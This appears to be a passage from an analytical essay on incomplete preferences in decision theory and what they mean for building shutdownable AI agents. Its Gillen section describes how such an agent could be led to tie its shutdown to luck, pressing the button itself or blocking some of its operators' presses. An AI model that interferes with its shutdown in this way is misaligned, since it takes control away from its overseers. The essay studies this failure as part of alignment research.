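Petersen replies that a completion may account for one choice but fail to predict the next. Suppose Kay chooses between the six-day holiday (A), the seven-day holiday (A+) and the course (B). She may pick A+ or B, which an observer might explain by supposing that she is indifferent between them. She then chooses between A+, B and a slightly improved course (B+). If she were indifferent between A+ and B, she would have to prefer B+ to A+, so the observer would predict B+. But Kay may well pick A+. Supposing instead that her preferences have a gap accounts for both choices.

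Other completions might do better than indifference, so it is worth going through everything Kay might do.

| From A, A+, B | From A+, B, B+ | A completion that accounts for both choices |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | A+ | Both holidays above both courses |
| A+ | B+ | B+ above A+, and A+ above B |
| B | B+ | Both courses above both holidays |
| B | A+ | None |

Only the choices in the last row show that Kay's preferences are incomplete. A completion that explained them would have to rank the ordinary course at least as high as the seven-day holiday, and the seven-day holiday at least as high as the improved course. It would then rank the ordinary course at least as high as the improved one, which contradicts her own preferences. An observer who watched her choose from many separate menus would eventually see a pair of choices like this and know that no completion could explain them.

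But suppose Kay plans for both menus together, as with her two summers, and again doesn't care about the order. The plan in the last row gives her a seven-day holiday and an ordinary course, when she could have had the same holiday and the improved course. DSM therefore rules out that plan, which is the only one that would have revealed her gap. Each of the three remaining plans is best according to some completion of her preferences.

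The menus therefore support Petersen when an agent faces a series of separate problems or when someone runs many copies of it, but they support Gillen when the agent foresees the whole series and treats it as one problem. Petersen can still correctly say that no single completion makes all three remaining plans acceptable. But that is a fact about what Kay might have done, and Wentworth and Gillen say such facts are of no use to a designer.

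Incomplete preferences would be useful if no single completion could produce the behaviour a designer wants. Shutdown seems to be such a case. Thornley wants an agent that won't pay to hasten or delay its shutdown by its operators. Suppose changing the shutdown time costs $1, and an agent with complete preferences values everything in dollars. If it won't pay to turn an early shutdown into a longer run, or to do the reverse, it must value the two within a dollar of each other. This can be true of a longer run that earns $10, but not also of one that earns $20, if the early shutdown is the same. An agent with a preferential gap between the early shutdown and each longer run can refuse to pay in both cases. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that support the same conclusion, and they cover cases in which causing or preventing shutdown requires the agent to give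 something up.

Wentworth came to agree that the desired behaviour would reveal a gap, and that no ordinary utility maximiser could produce that behaviour. His main remaining question was whether a capable agent following DSM would produce it. He suspected that such an agent would trade some situations off against others when making its initial plan, and that some of these trades would involve the shutdown button.

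### Gillen's lucky and unlucky runs

Gillen found an example of such a trade. An agent makes an observation, which has a 90 per cent chance of being lucky and is otherwise unlucky. It can then shut itself down early (S) or keep running. If it keeps running, it gets a good result (L) after a lucky observation and a worse result (U) after an unlucky one. The agent prefers L to U but has a preferential gap between S and each of them, as Thornley's proposal requires. By default, it handles these gaps by choosing S half the time, whatever it has observed.

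Now suppose the agent can commit to a plan before it makes the observation. It decides always to shut down after bad luck, which contributes 10 percentage points to the overall probability of shutdown. To keep that probability at 50 per cent, it needs another 40 points from the 90 per cent of cases in which it is lucky, so it shuts down in 40/90, or 44.4 per cent, of those.

| Plan | L | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|
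| Shut down half the time, whatever the observation | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Shut down always after bad luck, 44.4% of the time after good luck | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Shutdown is equally likely under both plans, so how the agent values it makes no difference. The new plan just moves five percentage points of probability from U to L. Every completion ranks L above U and therefore favours the new plan, so clause (a) of DSM rules out the default. A resolute agent will adopt the new plan or some other undominated one. The new plan is easy to carry out because the agent never has to choose something it likes less than an alternative.

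The incentive exists only before the observation. Once the agent knows it has been unlucky, it has no preference between its remaining options, U and S. An agent that doesn't plan ahead will keep tossing its coin. The ability to plan across the chance event, which Petersen's results depend on, gives the agent a reason to make its shutdown depend on its luck.

The example also shows the agent coming to act more as if its preferences were complete. No utility maximiser would have a reason to toss a coin after both observations, because S would have to be exactly as good as L and exactly as good as U. But an agent that regarded S and L as equally good and U as worse would be willing to follow the new plan.

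Gillen left out the human operators for simplicity, but says the example works the same way with them. Suppose they press the button in half of all runs, regardless of the agent's luck. The agent can get the same improvement by pressing the button itself after bad luck and blocking one in nine of the operators' presses after good luck. If interfering has no downside for the agent, leaving the button alone is a dominated plan, even though Thornley's agents are supposed to leave it alone.

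Thornley expects interference to leave the agent at least slightly worse off, and a small loss is normally enough to deter his agents, but it may not be enough here. One long run in ten is unlucky under the default plan and none are under the new plan, so the agent would be willing to give up as much as a tenth of the difference between L and U in each long run. The loss is a stronger deterrent if it also occurs in runs that end early. Some completions give much more weight to those runs than to long ones and would favour the default, so the new plan would be optional instead of required.

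The new plan improves only the overall odds, so Gillen isn't quite right to describe it as better state by state. The observation settles whether the agent can get L or U, and no plan can turn one into the other. The new plan replaces some cases of U with S after bad luck, and some cases of S with L after good luck. The agent has a preference gap between U and S and another between S and L, so there is no state in which it prefers the new plan's result.

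The example therefore depends on the same dispute as Kay's two envelopes. On the view that *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* calls Statewise Maximality, the agent may stick to its default, since the default is certain not to give it anything it likes less. One argument for this view is that an agent who knew how things would turn out would have no preference between the plans, so it doesn't need one beforehand. Francis and Gustafsson call this the Argument from Full Information and reject it. The value functions in Petersen's framework also favour the new plan. A designer could still build an agent that compares plans state by state, but that would only make the manipulative plan optional, and the agent would also pass up better odds in cases unrelated to shutdown.

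Thornley describes cases like Gillen's as examples of "managing the news" and acknowledges that they are a limitation of his proposal. The phrase comes from a debate about whether to judge an act by what it brings about or by what it indicates. Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that causal decision theorists accuse their opponents of favouring acts that bring good news about the world even when other acts would make the world better. Gillen's agent does something similar. Under the default plan, learning that the agent has kept running leaves the probability that it was lucky at 90 per cent. Under the new plan, learning this raises the probability to 100 per cent, although the agent has done nothing to make itself luckier.

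Thornley's proposal is vulnerable to this problem because it compares plans separately for each possible shutdown time. Compared this way, the new plan seems to improve the long runs, but it mostly selects which runs will be long. Calling this news management doesn't solve the problem for DSM, however. A causal decision theorist who added up the value of each plan, using any of the agent's value functions, would also favour the new one, because it actually raises the chance of ending up with L from 45 to 50 per cent.

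## The case that avoiding exploitation is too weak a test of competence

An agent can meet the conditions of every theorem about exploitation and still be bad at its job. Kay would be, for example, if her preferential gaps let her spend all summer staring at a wall. Wentworth's doubts about toy decision trees are close to this objection. He and Lorell also argue, in *Why Not Subagents?*, that an agent unwilling to swap two options in either direction wastes resources. How serious the problem is depends on how many plans are undominated and how bad the worst of them is.

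### How many plans are undominated

An agent with twenty yes-or-no decisions ahead of it has about a million plans. Suppose it cares about two things that it can't weigh against each other, and that each plan's scores on the two measures are random and independent. To find the undominated plans, line them all up from best to worst on one measure. A plan is undominated exactly when it beats every plan ahead of it on the other measure. The plan in tenth place has a one-in-ten chance of doing so, the plan in hundredth place has a one-in-a-hundred chance, and so on. The expected number of undominated plans is therefore

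1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 14.4.

Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, give a formula that also covers more measures. With n plans and d measures, the expected number is roughly

(ln n)^(d−1) / (d−1)!

when n is very large. For a million plans the formula comes out slightly low, at 13.8 for two measures and 95.4 for three. The exact integral behind it leads to these figures:

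| Independent measures | Expected undominated plans in a million |
|---|---|
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 104 |
| 5 | 1,880 |
| 10 | about 103,000 |
| 15 | about 533,000 |
| 40 | all but about one |

More than 99.9 per cent of the plans fail the dominance test when there are two or three measures, but about half pass when there are fifteen. Ilienko and Jin prove that there are almost no dominated plans once the number of measures exceeds about 2.9 times the natural logarithm of the number of plans. For an agent that faces only yes-or-no decisions, this threshold is about two measures per decision. So if the number of measures stays fixed, a longer horizon makes dominance a stricter test. The complaint that the test is too weak therefore applies mainly to agents with many incomparable goals.

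The scores of real plans aren't random, and this can leave many plans undominated. Suppose each of the twenty decisions is a choice between a point on one measure and a point on the other. Every plan then scores twenty points in total, so no plan dominates any other. Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012) note in *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* that in most problems where a combination of settings must serve several objectives, the number of undominated solutions grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) reports the proportion of undominated solutions in a family of artificial test problems, where a solution is a string of settings whose effects depend on one another. Fewer than 5 per cent of solutions were undominated with two objectives, about 50 per cent with seven, and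 more than 99 per cent with twenty.

These numbers also depend on how far the measures agree. With two measures, the undominated plans range from only the best plan, when the measures agree perfectly, to every plan, when they conflict perfectly. Verel and colleagues varied the correlation in problems with eighteen binary settings, small enough to check all 262,144 solutions, and found that the number of undominated solutions changed by several orders of magnitude. *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) likewise reports that the number falls as the correlation rises. Many measures can't all conflict strongly with one another. Five measures, for example, can't all have pairwise correlations below −0.25. An agent with many goals may still have few undominated plans if whatever serves one goal tends to serve the others.

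### Large sacrifices for small gains

Even a short list of undominated plans can include foolish ones. Suppose a delivery firm can't compare punctuality with fuel. One schedule delivers 9,990 of 10,000 parcels on time and burns 1,000 litres of diesel. Another delivers 9,991 on time and burns 5,000 litres. Neither dominates the other, so the firm may burn an extra 4,000 litres to deliver one more parcel on time. It may also deliver thousands of parcels late to save a single litre. This is because dominance depends only on whether a plan does better or worse on each measure, not on how much better or worse.

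The firm is in this position because it accepts every exchange rate between parcels and diesel. Kay's gap in the uncertain souring tree was narrower, since she thought the painting course was worth between three and nine days of holiday. If the firm decided that one more punctual parcel is worth at least one litre and at most 100, it would have to reject the wasteful schedule. It could still have a gap between two schedules that differ by one parcel and 50 litres. So an agent can have gaps without being open to absurd trade-offs, as long as somebody limits the exchange rates. The theorems about exploitation hold with or without such limits.

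### Best under some completion

Another way to tighten the test is to ask for more than an undominated plan. Suppose Kay has ten days and two value functions, one that counts days at the beach and one that counts days of painting. She has three plans:

| Plan | Beach | Painting |
|---|---|---|
| All beach | 10 | 0 |
| All painting | 0 | 10 |
| Split trip, with two days lost to travel | 4 | 4 |

The split trip is undominated, because it has more painting than the first plan and more beach than the second. But no weighting of the two functions makes it best. If beach days have weight w and painting days have weight 1 − w, the split trip is worth 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4, whatever w is. The other plans are worth 10w and 10(1 − w), and one of these is always at least 5. (Someone who enjoys variety for its own sake might well choose the split trip, but then these two functions would not represent her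 preferences.)

A stricter rule, E-admissibility, permits a plan only if it is best, or tied for best, under at least one completion that ranks gambles by expected value. For Kay, those completions are the weighted averages of her two functions, so the rule excludes the split trip and her risky plan in the uncertain souring tree. Verel and colleagues call a solution supported if some weighting of the objectives makes it best, and point out that a search that adds up weighted objectives can find only supported solutions. In their test problems, nearly all the undominated solutions were supported when the correlation between objectives was 0.9, so the stricter rule excludes little when an agent's goals mostly agree.

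The stricter rule is probably not a better test of competence, though. It removes Kay's compromise and keeps both extremes. It also lets the delivery firm burn its 4,000 litres, because that schedule is best whenever punctuality has enough weight. To rule out bad extremes, the firm has to narrow the range of weightings.

Some philosophers who accept gaps also deny that an undominated option is always permissible. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, discusses a puzzle with two boxes, one containing tickets for a safari and the other tickets for a scuba holiday. Someone puts $50 into one of the boxes on Monday and takes one of them on Tuesday. On Tuesday she prefers neither box, but if she takes the one without the money, she has wasted $50. Bradley concludes that this choice is impermissible even though nothing available on Tuesday is better. He considers a solution from the philosopher Sarah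 Moss, in which the agent identifies with one of its completions and chooses whatever is best by that standard. Such an agent satisfies the stricter rule automatically, but while it sticks to one completion, Wentworth and Gillen can say that its gaps make no difference.

### A coin toss between two extremes

Randomising seems to remove the difference between the two rules. If Kay tosses a coin between all beach and all painting, she gets five days of each on average, which beats the split trip's four of each on both functions. So if the coin toss is an option, it dominates the split trip. But the toss will actually give her ten days of one and none of the other, and it is odd that she should have to prefer the gamble to the split trip when she prefers neither of its outcomes to that trip.

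Lederman (2023) presents a puzzle about this in *Of marbles and matchsticks*. Mira has five marbles and five matchsticks and would like more of both. She has no preference between keeping what she has and making either of two trades: giving up two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles. Lederman offers her a coin toss between these trades. On average it gains her one marble and one matchstick, which she would gladly accept as a gift. But under a principle he calls Negative Dominance, she may prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some prize of the first to some prize of the second, so she may not prefer the coin toss to keeping what she has.

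Lederman at first found it obvious that Mira needn't prefer the coin toss. He changed his mind because of an argument that runs as follows, given that she is neutral about risk and values her tenth marble as much as her fourth:

1. An even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks is exactly as good to her as no gamble at all. The same goes for four marbles.
2. So she is also indifferent to rolling a four-sided die that brings a gain of four matchsticks, a loss of four matchsticks, a gain of four marbles or a loss of four marbles.
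3. Now improve the die. Whenever she loses four of one thing, she also receives four of the other. She must prefer the improved die to what she has.
4. Two of the four results now bring her four matchsticks, along with a loss of either no marbles or four. Together they are as good as four matchsticks for two marbles. The other two results are as good as four marbles for two matchsticks. So the improved die is as good as Lederman's coin toss.

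Steps 2 and 4 rely on Independence, the principle that replacing part of a gamble with something equally good leaves the gamble as good as before. Mira must therefore give up either Independence or Negative Dominance. Lederman develops a theory that gives up Independence. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* instead rejects Negative Dominance, using the example of a choice between a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday and a coin toss between two other jobs, one with $100,000 and 55 days and the other with $200,000 and 5 days. The coin toss averages only $150,000 and 30 days. It seems reasonable to prefer the certain job to the coin toss without preferring it to either of the other two jobs.

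Petersen's framework satisfies Independence rather than Negative Dominance, because it compares gambles by their expected value on each function. Kay must therefore prefer the coin toss to the split trip. A theory that keeps Negative Dominance permits more plans, because under it she may take the split trip even when she could toss a coin instead.

### Opaque sweetening

A related dispute about cases like Kay's two envelopes, which philosophers call opaque sweetening, affects how many gambles an agent may accept. The sweetened envelope holds A+ on heads and B+ on tails, and the plain one holds B on heads and A on tails.

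Stochastic Dominance requires Kay to prefer the sweetened envelope because it gives her the same chances of better outcomes, while Statewise Maximality lets her take either. Which principle is right can matter a great deal. An agent might have a gap between holidays and courses that remains however much either is improved, like the gaps in Thornley's proposal. Statewise Maximality would let that agent take the plain envelope even if the sweetened one contained a year's holiday or a year's course.

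Francis and Gustafsson reject the Argument from Full Information for Statewise Maximality because Kay can't always defer to a better-informed self. Suppose one ticket gives her seven days on heads and six on tails, and another gives her six on heads and seven on tails. Kay should be indifferent between the tickets now, even though a better-informed Kay certainly would not be.

They then argue directly for Stochastic Dominance. Call Kay coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if, when a coin will decide which of them she gets, she doesn't mind which outcome goes with which side. She prefers a holiday to a week in bed with flu, but she doesn't mind whether heads or tails brings the holiday. She feels the same way about the course and the flu. Francis and Gustafsson show that she must then be coin-flip indifferent between the holiday and the course as well, although she can't compare them.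 Their proof uses four gambles over three equally likely states, given here with Kay's outcomes:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holiday | Course | Flu |
| 2 | Flu | Course | Holiday |
| 3 | Course | Flu | Holiday |
| 4 | Course | Holiday | Flu |

In each step down the table, the flu swaps places with either the holiday or the course, and the outcome in the remaining state stays the same. The Sure-Thing Principle lets Kay ignore a state in which two gambles have the same outcome, so she is indifferent at every step. By transitivity, gamble 1 is as good as gamble 4. These two gambles have the same outcome in state 3, and the holiday and the course are swapped between the other two states, so Kay doesn't mind which of those two states brings the holiday.

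A reversed envelope has the six-day holiday on heads and the course on tails. Kay is indifferent between it and the plain envelope, since only the sides of the coin have changed. But she prefers the sweetened envelope to the reversed one, because the sweetened one is better however the coin lands. By transitivity, she must prefer the sweetened envelope to the plain one.

To resist this argument, a defender of Statewise Maximality has to give up transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle or Kay's indifference about which side of the coin brings the flu. Francis and Gustafsson think that giving up this indifference would mean abandoning reasoning about chances almost entirely. That seems a lot to give up in order to permit taking the plain envelope. Their conclusion is also compatible with Negative Dominance, because the seven-day holiday in the sweetened envelope is better than the six-day one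 in the plain envelope. So someone could accept Stochastic Dominance and still let Mira turn down the coin toss.

### Keeping what one has

Some rules for agents with incomplete preferences not only permit poor results but require them. The economist Truman Bewley proposed that such an agent keeps the status quo unless it strictly prefers a change, which he called inertia. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, explains that Bewley's agent has a set of probability estimates instead of one, and prefers one option to another only if it is better on every estimate. Economists have used this rule to explain why people are reluctant to trade under uncertainty. John and David follow the same rule when each can veto a change of pizza.

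In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley calls the paper's version a myopic veto rule and grants that it fails in sweetening trees. The rule also becomes very restrictive as the number of measures grows. If scores are random and independent, an offer beats what the agent holds on all d measures with probability 1/2^d. With ten measures, an average of one offer in 1,024 is better on every measure and one is worse on every measure. In the other 1,022 cases, the agent has a preferential gap and refuses, even when accepting would have led to something better.

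If Stochastic Dominance is right, inertia can leave an agent with a worse prospect even when no offer leads to another. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Kay starts with the six-day holiday or the ordinary course, and someone then offers her a slightly improved version of the one she didn't get. If she always refuses, she has an even chance of A or B. If she always accepts, she has an even chance of A+ or B+. These are the prospects in her two envelopes, so Stochastic Dominance favours always accepting over always refusing. But once the coin has landed, she has no preference between what she has and what she is offered, so inertia makes her refuse. DSM would let her plan from the start to accept.

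### Fewer and narrower gaps

Defenders of incomplete preferences can reply that an agent needn't have many gaps in its preferences. The counts above assume that the agent can't compare any of its measures, but no theorem about exploitation requires this assumption.

One way to limit gaps is to tie them to what is at stake. In Hill's model, an agent has a gap only when its confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the importance of the decision. In his example, someone has seen fifteen balls drawn from an urn, nine black and six white, and can bet on the next one. A bet that wins $15 on black and loses $10 on white is favourable if the chance of black is above 40 per cent. The draws are decent evidence that it is, so she may prefer to take the bet. She may still have no preference about a bet that wins $1.5 million and loses $1 million, although it is favourable above the same 40 per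 cent. Bewley's model doesn't allow this difference, because it treats the large bet as a scaled-up version of the small one.

Hill's agent can therefore make everyday decisions as if its preferences were complete. But the gaps in its preferences appear in the most important decisions, where competence matters most. Hill describes two ways for it to choose when it must. It can use only the beliefs it holds with enough confidence, like a government that bases its climate policy on full scientific certainty, or all its beliefs, including hunches, like an entrepreneur who trusts a gut feeling. Either can yield a definite choice, so what the agent achieves in important decisions depends on which it uses and how good its beliefs are.

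Another way is to confine preference gaps to one chosen dimension, as Thornley's proposal does with the time of shutdown. The agent's preferences can then be complete among plans of the same length. If each plan led to a known shutdown time and there were twenty possible times, at most twenty of a million plans would be undominated, ignoring ties. Each would be the best plan for its length, so staring at the wall would be ruled out unless the agent could do nothing better in that time.

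The reply is weaker when the agent doesn't know when shutdown will come. The agent then compares plans separately for each possible shutdown time, so each time acts as a separate measure of a plan. If these measures were independent, fifteen possible times would leave about half of one million plans undominated. In practice the measures should be strongly correlated, because a plan that goes well if shutdown comes in the third year will usually go well if it comes in the fourth, so the undominated set is probably much smaller.

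Dominance would still permit some bad plans. An agent could put everything into a project that pays off only if it runs for the full term. Dominance permits this as long as the project does slightly better than every alternative over the full term, however unlikely the full term is. A designer could prevent this by giving each shutdown time a fixed weight, regardless of how the agent changes its probability. But fixed weights would not remove the incentive Gillen found, because his agent's new plan improves the long runs and leaves the short ones unchanged, whatever their weights.

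## Does the agent drift between goals it cannot compare?

An agent that considers only good plans can still fail by never finishing one. It switches back and forth between two plans until it has no time left to finish either. Kay would do this if she spent the summer packing for the beach, unpacking to buy paints, and packing again.

Drift means switching between incomparable goals in a way that delays or prevents reaching any of them. A single arbitrary choice at the start is not drift. If Kay tosses a coin in June and then paints for two months, she has lost nothing. Switching is also harmless when it doesn't set back either goal. If the beach and the art school are on the same railway line, Kay can change her mind as often as she likes until the line divides. In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen points out that an agent offered the same menu twice may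 pick differently the second time. That is harmless too, as long as the first pick doesn't make the second worse. An agent that turns back because it finds the road ahead blocked is not drifting either.

### A mule between two goals

Petersen's mule, which can't compare hay with water, is a convenient model. The mule starts midway between the two, ten steps from each, so every step towards one is a step away from the other. It tosses a fair coin to pick a direction, walks k steps, where k divides 10, and tosses again. How long does it take to reach either goal?

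Count distance in blocks of k steps, so that each goal is n = 10/k blocks away. Let T(x) be the expected number of tosses still to come when the mule is x blocks from the midpoint. One toss moves it a block to either side with equal probability, so

T(x) = 1 + ½T(x − 1) + ½T(x + 1),

and T is zero at both goals. The solution is T(x) = n² − x². From the midpoint the mule therefore needs n² tosses on average, and since each toss is worth k steps, it walks n²k = 100/k steps.

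| Steps between tosses | Expected tosses | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

This example is an illustration with numbers from no real system, but it shows why drift matters more over long horizons. When the goals are D steps away, the expected time to reach one is D²/k. If the mule tosses at every step, moving the goals from 10 to 100 steps away raises the expected time from 100 steps to 10,000. With goals 10 steps away and a deadline of 20 steps, a mule that tosses at every step has about a 5 per cent chance of reaching a goal in time.

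Tossing a fresh coin at every step is an extreme form of indecision. Suppose instead that the mule usually keeps going and turns round with probability q at each step. The expected time is then

(D + qD(D − 2)) / (1 − q).

A tendency to waver that does little harm in short tasks can do a lot of harm in long ones. If the agent turns round one time in ten, it needs 20 steps to reach goals that are 10 steps away, twice the direct route. For goals 100 steps away, it needs 1,200 steps, twelve times the direct route. To take only twice the direct route at that distance, it would have to turn round only one time in a hundred.

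The model assumes that progress towards one goal destroys progress towards the other, which isn't true of many real tasks. Suppose the agent has two reports to write, each needing ten sessions of work, and tosses a coin before each session to decide which to work on. It finishes the first report after about 16.5 sessions on average and never later than the nineteenth, and it has finished both after twenty. If each report needs 100 sessions, the agent still finishes the first in less than twice the minimum time. So frequent switching is harmful only if it wastes work that the agent has already done or uses up time before a deadline.

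### Which rules stop the mule turning back

We assume for now that the mule would rather reach either goal sooner than later, but that no difference in arrival time is large enough to make it prefer hay to water or water to hay. We also assume that it tosses a coin whenever its choice rule permits both directions.

A myopic mule compares only the positions it could reach with its next step. One is nearer the hay and the other nearer the water, and it prefers neither, so it tosses a coin at every step and takes 100 steps on average. If it followed Bewley's rule of inertia instead, it would never leave the midpoint, because it would have no preference between standing still and moving either way.

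A naive mule looks ahead all the way to both goals, but this doesn't help. At the start it rules out every plan except walking straight to the hay or straight to the water, either of which gets it there at step 10. After one step towards the hay, it can have hay at step 10 or water at step 12. The two-step difference is too small to make it prefer the hay, so it may turn round. It faces the same choice at every later step, and again needs 100 steps on average.

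DSM prevents this. The choice has the same structure as Kay's souring tree, with early water in place of the six-day holiday, hay in place of the course, and late water in place of the five-day holiday. Late water was dominated at the start and the hay wasn't, so clause (b) rules out turning back. The same argument applies after every further step, so a DSM mule reaches its goal in 10 steps, provided it can keep track of what it ruled out.

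A resolute mule also takes 10 steps, because it carries out whichever direct plan it picked at the start.

Wentworth objects to DSM because, after its first step, the DSM mule behaves just like a mule that prefers hay. In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen answers a similar complaint by pointing out that there are options between which DSM never forces a choice. An agent facing two of these might end up "always choosing X, always Y, switching back and forth, whatever". But if switching wastes effort, and that waste isn't a loss under the agent's preferences, DSM allows the agent to drift.

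### When late arrival counts as no worse

DSM stops the mule only because late water is worse than early water. If the mule doesn't care when it gets water, water at step 12 isn't dominated, so clause (b) rules nothing out. The expected times in that case are as follows.

| Mule | Late arrival is worse | Arrival time doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 100 | 100 |
| Naive | 100 | 100 |
| DSM | 10 | 100 |
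| Resolute | 10 | 10, if it picks a direct plan |

The last entry needs its condition because a plan to wander for 40 steps and then fetch the hay is now as good as any other, and a resolute mule that happened to pick that plan would carry it out.

The DSM mule in the right-hand column does nothing wrong by its own standards. A mule with complete preferences that regarded hay and water as equal and didn't mind waiting would dither in the same way. The dithering harms whoever needed the job done. A deadline limits the damage, since missing both goals is worse than reaching either. If the mule has 20 steps, DSM lets it wander only while it can still reach a goal in time, so it always arrives by step 20. With no deadline, the mule can keep replacing one plan that ends in hay or water with another and never arrive. Petersen's theorems don't exclude this, because they cover only finite trees.

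A mule might also be indifferent to each two-step delay and yet much prefer arriving at step 10 to arriving at step 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case with this structure, Warren Quinn's self-torturer. He wears a device that delivers electric current at settings from 0 to 1,000 and gets $10,000 each time he moves up one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up, although he would much rather be at 0 than at 1,000. The mule's preferences violate Suzumura consistency, because a chain of equally good delays leads from step 10 to step 100, which is strictly worse. Strong maximality then gives no guidance, because it removes arrival at step 100, then arrival at step 98 for being exactly as good, and so on down the chain until no plan is left. DSM protects an agent only if the agent counts even a small delay as a small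 loss.

Thornley's (2025) proposal for shutdown, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, raises a related problem. Its central requirement is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the whole course of events up to shutdown. Suppose a run ends as soon as the mule reaches a goal. Getting water at step 10 and getting it at step 12 are then trajectories of different lengths, so a POST agent has no preference between them. Getting water early therefore doesn't dominate getting it late, and DSM permits the mule to turn back.

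The problem goes away if the run continues after the mule arrives. Suppose the run always ends at step 50. Drinking from step 10 to step 50 is better than drinking from step 12 to step 50, and the two trajectories have the same length, so DSM again rules out the detour. The same holds if the mule doesn't know when the run will end, because arriving earlier is at least as good for every possible end time and better for most of them. Many simple training environments end a run as soon as the agent succeeds, so whoever trains an agent like the mule should avoid that setup.

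Thornley's agents should also have fewer occasions to drift than the mule, since they can rank hay against water whenever the trajectories are the same length. Thornley proves that an agent that satisfies POST and some other conditions will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. Such an agent can compare most of its uncertain plans on a common scale, so it is less often undecided about which to follow.

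### Narrow gaps and distant goals

The mule's gap so far has been so wide that it would leave hay one step away for water nineteen steps away. Most gaps are probably narrower. Suppose the naive mule prefers the nearer goal whenever it is at least six steps closer than the other. Three steps towards the hay are then enough to settle the matter, because the hay is 7 steps away and the water 13. In general, if the mule dithers until it is m steps from the midpoint and then walks straight on, its expected time is

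m² + (D − m).

With m = 3 and goals 10 steps away, that is 16 steps. With goals 100 steps away it is 106, only slightly more than the direct route. Even a naive agent is therefore fairly safe from drift if its gaps stay narrow while its tasks get longer, but the permanent gaps that Thornley wants give no such protection.

The same formula applies when the goals lie beyond the agent's planning horizon. Suppose a DSM mule can see only five steps ahead and cares only about whether it reaches a goal within that distance. From the midpoint it sees neither goal, so all its plans look equally good and none has ever been dominated. It wanders until it is five steps from one of the goals, which takes 25 steps on average, and then walks the last five, for an expected total of 30 steps instead of 10. If the goals are 100 steps away and the horizon is still five, the expected total is 9,030.

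Resoluteness doesn't fully solve this either, because the mule can be resolute only about plans it has made. A five-step plan to walk towards the hay gets it halfway, where the hay comes into view. But from the midpoint, a five-step plan to walk out and back looks just as good, and it makes no progress. The mule needs some sign of progress it can recognise within five steps. A designer could provide one by having the mule pick a goal first and then judge each short plan by how much closer it gets to that goal. Progress would then depend on the choice of goal, which the mule must not reconsider every five steps.

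### What philosophers advise

Philosophers have long discussed people who switch between options they can't compare, though usually their examples involve one change of mind, not dozens. Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, considers a student who can stay in France or leave for Britain. He chooses to stay, then leaves the next day on slightly worse terms. Broome thinks that in such cases it is vague which option is better. However one makes the comparison precise, either leaving on the first day's terms was better than staying, or staying was better than leaving on the second day's terms. So the student has definitely done something wrong, though there may be no answer as to which choice was wrong.

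Broome rejects the argument, which he attributes to Luke Elson, that because the student stayed on the first day, he ought to stay on the second. Suppose both ways of leaving were clearly better than staying. The student would then have been wrong to stay on the first day, but he should still leave on the second and correct the mistake as well as he can. An earlier choice doesn't necessarily constrain a later one. Broome's essay *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001) likewise argues that intending to do something is not itself a reason to do it.

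Broome would therefore let the mule turn round once, because its first step may have been the mistake. This excuse gets weaker with repetition. On any precise comparison that favours either the hay or the water, the same direction is right every time the mule is back at the midpoint, so a mule that keeps alternating repeatedly goes the wrong way.

The philosopher Ruth Chang is more permissive. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, she imagines someone who chooses a career in interior design over one in banking, then gives it up for the same banking career without the year-end bonus. This person ends up with something worse than she could have had a moment earlier, which Chang calls normative leakage. Broome must find a mistake somewhere in the sequence, but Chang thinks there need be none. In her view, people would only discover what they should do if the better option were always settled in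 advance, whereas hard choices let them decide the direction of their own lives and change it, even when they lose something by doing so.

This is plausible for someone who changes careers once. But Chang's reason for permitting the first switch also seems to permit the fiftieth, and by then it is hard to say that the person is directing her life. Commitment offers some help. Chang (2017) argues in *Hard Choices* that committing to an option creates a new reason to choose it, which can make it the option the person has most reason to choose. The alternative is to "drift", by which Chang means choosing without putting oneself behind the choice, as many law students do. A law student who drifts in this sense may still go straight through to a degree, so she need not drift in the sense that the mule does. Chang thinks both committing and drifting are rational. She also distinguishes commitments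 from resolute choices, since a commitment can be undone the next moment. So even a mule that commits to the hay will walk straight to it only if the commitment lasts all ten steps.

The most direct advice against drift comes from Michael Bratman, whose view Chrisoula Andreou sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice. Bratman thinks there is a general rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. A planner that follows this advice picks the hay or the water and keeps going, even though its preferences would allow it to turn back. Andreou is sympathetic but says it is "a big if" whether Bratman and other defenders of resoluteness are right. She also describes ways of managing without resoluteness, such as arranging penalties for abandoning a plan. These work well for people who are tempted by immediate rewards, but they may not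 work for agents with preference gaps. A small fee for turning round makes the water slightly worse, but, like the delay, it still leaves the mule with no preference between the water and the hay. A gate that closes behind the mule would work, as would a fee large enough to create a preference.

Whether turning back is irrational hardly matters to someone designing an artificial agent, who can build in a habit of carrying on either way. But according to the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang thinks AI systems must be able to recognise hard cases if they are to be aligned with human values, and that they can't make commitments on people's behalf. That suggests a system that stops at the midpoint and asks someone to pick a goal. It would avoid drift as long as that person didn't keep changing her mind.

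### How to find out whether costly drift is common

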